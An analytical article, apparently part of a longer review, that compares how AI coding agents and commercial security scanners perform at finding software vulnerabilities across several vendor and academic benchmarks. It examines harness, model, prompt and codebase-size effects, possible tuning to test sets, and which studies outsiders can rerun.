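This pattern would appear even if every published number were correct, because a company is unlikely to publish a test that it lost. Vendors also know how to get the best results from their own products, and they choose the code, the scoring method and the reference list of flaws. Snyk went furthest in VulnBench JS 1.0, where it used its own analyser's findings as the reference list.

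### Explanations with a controlled test behind them

Several of the tests change the harness but keep the model. Semgrep raised Opus 4.8's recall from 12.6% to 43.5% by replacing a prompt with its own harness, and Revelio also did better with enforced stages than with a prompt that described them. So changing the harness can change which tool wins, but a specialised harness doesn't always help. In January, RepoAudit did far worse than Codex on the same model. Claude Security cost about 90 times as much in total as the prompt with Opus 4.8 and found no more flaws. In RealVuln, the other specialised scanner, GitHub's SecLab agent, came 14th of 15.

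Moya concludes from the Fluid Attacks test that the system around the model mattered more than the model. With GPT-5.5, AI SAST found 19 flaws and Codex found nine. AI SAST found 47 with Opus 4.8, while Claude Code found eight with Opus 4.7. But changing only the model inside AI SAST moved its recall from 19% to 72%, a larger change than either of those. The comparisons with Codex and Claude Code may also be unequal. Moya estimated the cost of AI SAST on the two larger models from a "targeted run" and doesn't explain what it targeted. If it covered only the files with snippets, AI SAST searched much less code than the agents, which had to search whole codebases.

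Other tests confirm that the model matters, although newer models don't always find more flaws. Ubl and Dodds tested different models in the DeepSec scanner, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.58 while Grok 4.5 scored 15.58. But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, IRIS found 33 of the 105 flaws instead of 43. Its precision rose from 5% to 7% because it filed far fewer reports.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In earlier tests, Semgrep's product had seven to eight times the recall of a model with a prompt. The company then improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall and cut the lead to 3.5 times. To its credit, Semgrep published the smaller number. A vendor that stopped at the first prompt could have accurately reported about twice the advantage.

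Supplying more information can also change the gap, as it did for memory leaks in the function-list experiment. A different F-score would have changed the winner in both RealVuln and DeepSource's test.

The effect of spending is harder to judge because nobody ran the competitors at equal budgets. Like Revelio, two of the vendors' products cost more in total to run than their rivals. AI SAST with gpt-5-mini cost 2.2 times as much as Claude Code, and Semgrep Multimodal cost 2.8 times as much as its main baseline. Some of their extra finds may come from doing more work. Claude Security's large bill shows that spending more isn't enough by itself, but we don't know what Claude Code would have found with twice the budget.

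### Explanations that are still guesses

The sharpest conflict is over cross-site scripting. In January, Codex found 14 of 28 such flaws and Claude Code found 18. In the Fluid Attacks test, Codex found two of 50 and Claude Code found none. Fluid Attacks used newer models (GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4 for Codex, and Opus 4.7 instead of Sonnet 4.6 for Claude Code), so older models can't explain its lower detection rates.

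Model age may still explain part of the difference from older tests. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reported 14% precision for Claude Code with Sonnet 4, while Semgrep's 2026 test reported 71.4% for a prompt with Opus 4.8. The code and the prompt also differed, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. The older agents also gave inconsistent results, with three identical runs on one application producing three, six and then eleven findings.

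A second possible reason is that the prompts covered different numbers of weakness types. Li and colleagues told the agents which weakness type to look for. Fluid Attacks used one prompt for two types, told the agents to ignore all others, and suggested dangerous functions to look for in each programming language. Adding one more type to a prompt is unlikely to cut recall from more than half to almost nothing. RealVuln's prompt gave only minimal guidance on weakness types, and Sonnet still found half of the flaws. None of the seven studies compared separate prompts for each type with a single prompt for all types, using the same agent and the same code.

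The amount of code to search looks like a better explanation. RealVuln's applications average fewer than 800 lines, so a model can read all of one. DeepSource showed the tools a change containing the vulnerable file, which had at most 1,000 lines, and Hou and colleagues named the vulnerable file. In all three tests, the leading coding agents or models found about half the flaws or more. In the Fluid Attacks test, the average version had about 1.4 million lines, and the agents received the whole codebase without knowing where the 200 snippets in the answer key were. Moya reports that Codex ran for 5.1 minutes, presumably per codebase, which is too short to read more than a small part of one.

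Two vendors make a similar argument. Semgrep says models miss up to 90% of endpoints when they have to find them on their own, but doesn't publish the measurements. Johnson and Durieux report that Claude and Codex examined less than 10% of the security-relevant code in one large Java codebase. Both companies sell products that promise better coverage, so independent evidence would be useful. It should also be easy to collect, since researchers can log which files an agent opens and check whether they include the vulnerable one.

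But failing to look can't be the whole explanation. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models searched one difficult repository for 27 flaws that let users reach other people's records. Over five runs each, they found only eight between them. Semgrep Multimodal found only two of the other 19, even though it lists the endpoints first. Its average recall per scan was 21%, compared with 14% to 16% for the models, a much smaller lead than in the June test. The lead may have shrunk partly because the product ran on the older Opus 4.6.

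Semgrep's researchers read the code at the missed locations and found that the models had caught every such flaw in the code for downloading files but missed the same mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. They suspect the models had learned the textbook example rather than the general problem. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on one repository and they didn't test it separately.

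Artificial test code can also make tools look better than they are. In a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Konstantinov (2025) contrasted static analysers' detection rates of 80% to 100% on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small synthetic programs, with 0% on more realistic flaws. The two sets contain different flaws, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realistic code. It also isn't direct evidence about coding agents.

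The hardest suspicion to test is that a vendor tuned its product on the test set. The RealVuln answers have been public since the benchmark's release, and Kolega.Dev's developers wrote the benchmark. Hasan's *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* reports 95% recall for a later version, Kolega Enterprise, up from 81% in the RealVuln paper. The best general model in Hasan's ranking, GPT-5.5, reaches 58%. Tuning could explain the increase, but so could a legitimate improvement to the product. Kolega Enterprise may also flag more code, since Hasan doesn't report its precision.

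Moya says Fluid Attacks tuned nothing to its test set and fixed the scope before the first scan, but outsiders can't confirm either. Semgrep went further by renaming variables and functions in the code and scanning it again, to see whether a tool relied on familiar names. About 78% of the findings from Semgrep's product survived, the same share as for GPT-5.5, while all of Opus 4.8's did, though the confidence intervals are wide. The check can't detect every kind of tuning, because developers could improve how their product searches one repository without using any names. Testing a frozen version of each product on new flaws its developers had never seen would provide much stronger evidence.

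### What an outsider can rerun

| Comparison | Public material | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Scripts, prompts, labels and detailed results | Rerun the tools and recheck the labels |
| Hou and colleagues | Revelio's code, the prompts and the CyberGym cases | Rerun Revelio and the coding agents |
| Pellew and Raza | Labels, code versions, prompt, raw outputs and scoring code | Rescore every scanner and rerun the general models |
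| DeepSource | Verdicts for all eight tools and the Claude Code prompt | Recheck the verdicts and recalculate the scores |
| Moya | The coding agents' prompt | Try the prompt on other code |
| Semgrep | Summary scores | Check the arithmetic |
| Johnson and Durieux | Summary scores and a few examples | Check the examples |

Among the vendors, Pellew and Raza did the most to let others check their work. A critic who dislikes F3 can rank the scanners by another score, and one who disputes a label can change it and rerun the scoring code. The scoring can favor reports that list several locations, because such a report can earn credit for several flaws but counts as only one false alarm if it matches nothing. The general models couldn't benefit from this rule because they had to give a single file and line per finding, but the raw outputs should show how much it helped the other scanners. Kolega.Dev's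 internals remain secret, so outsiders can verify how its reports were scored but not how the product produced them.

DeepSource's files allow a similar check. DeepSource instructed Claude Code not to report denial-of-service flaws, in which an attacker makes a program unavailable, and to report only findings with a confidence of at least 0.7. Any denial-of-service flaws among the 82 were therefore likely misses for Claude Code. An outsider can remove them from the list and recalculate every tool's recall. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results without seeing the tools' names, which reduces the risk of favouritism, and anyone can read its individual verdicts.
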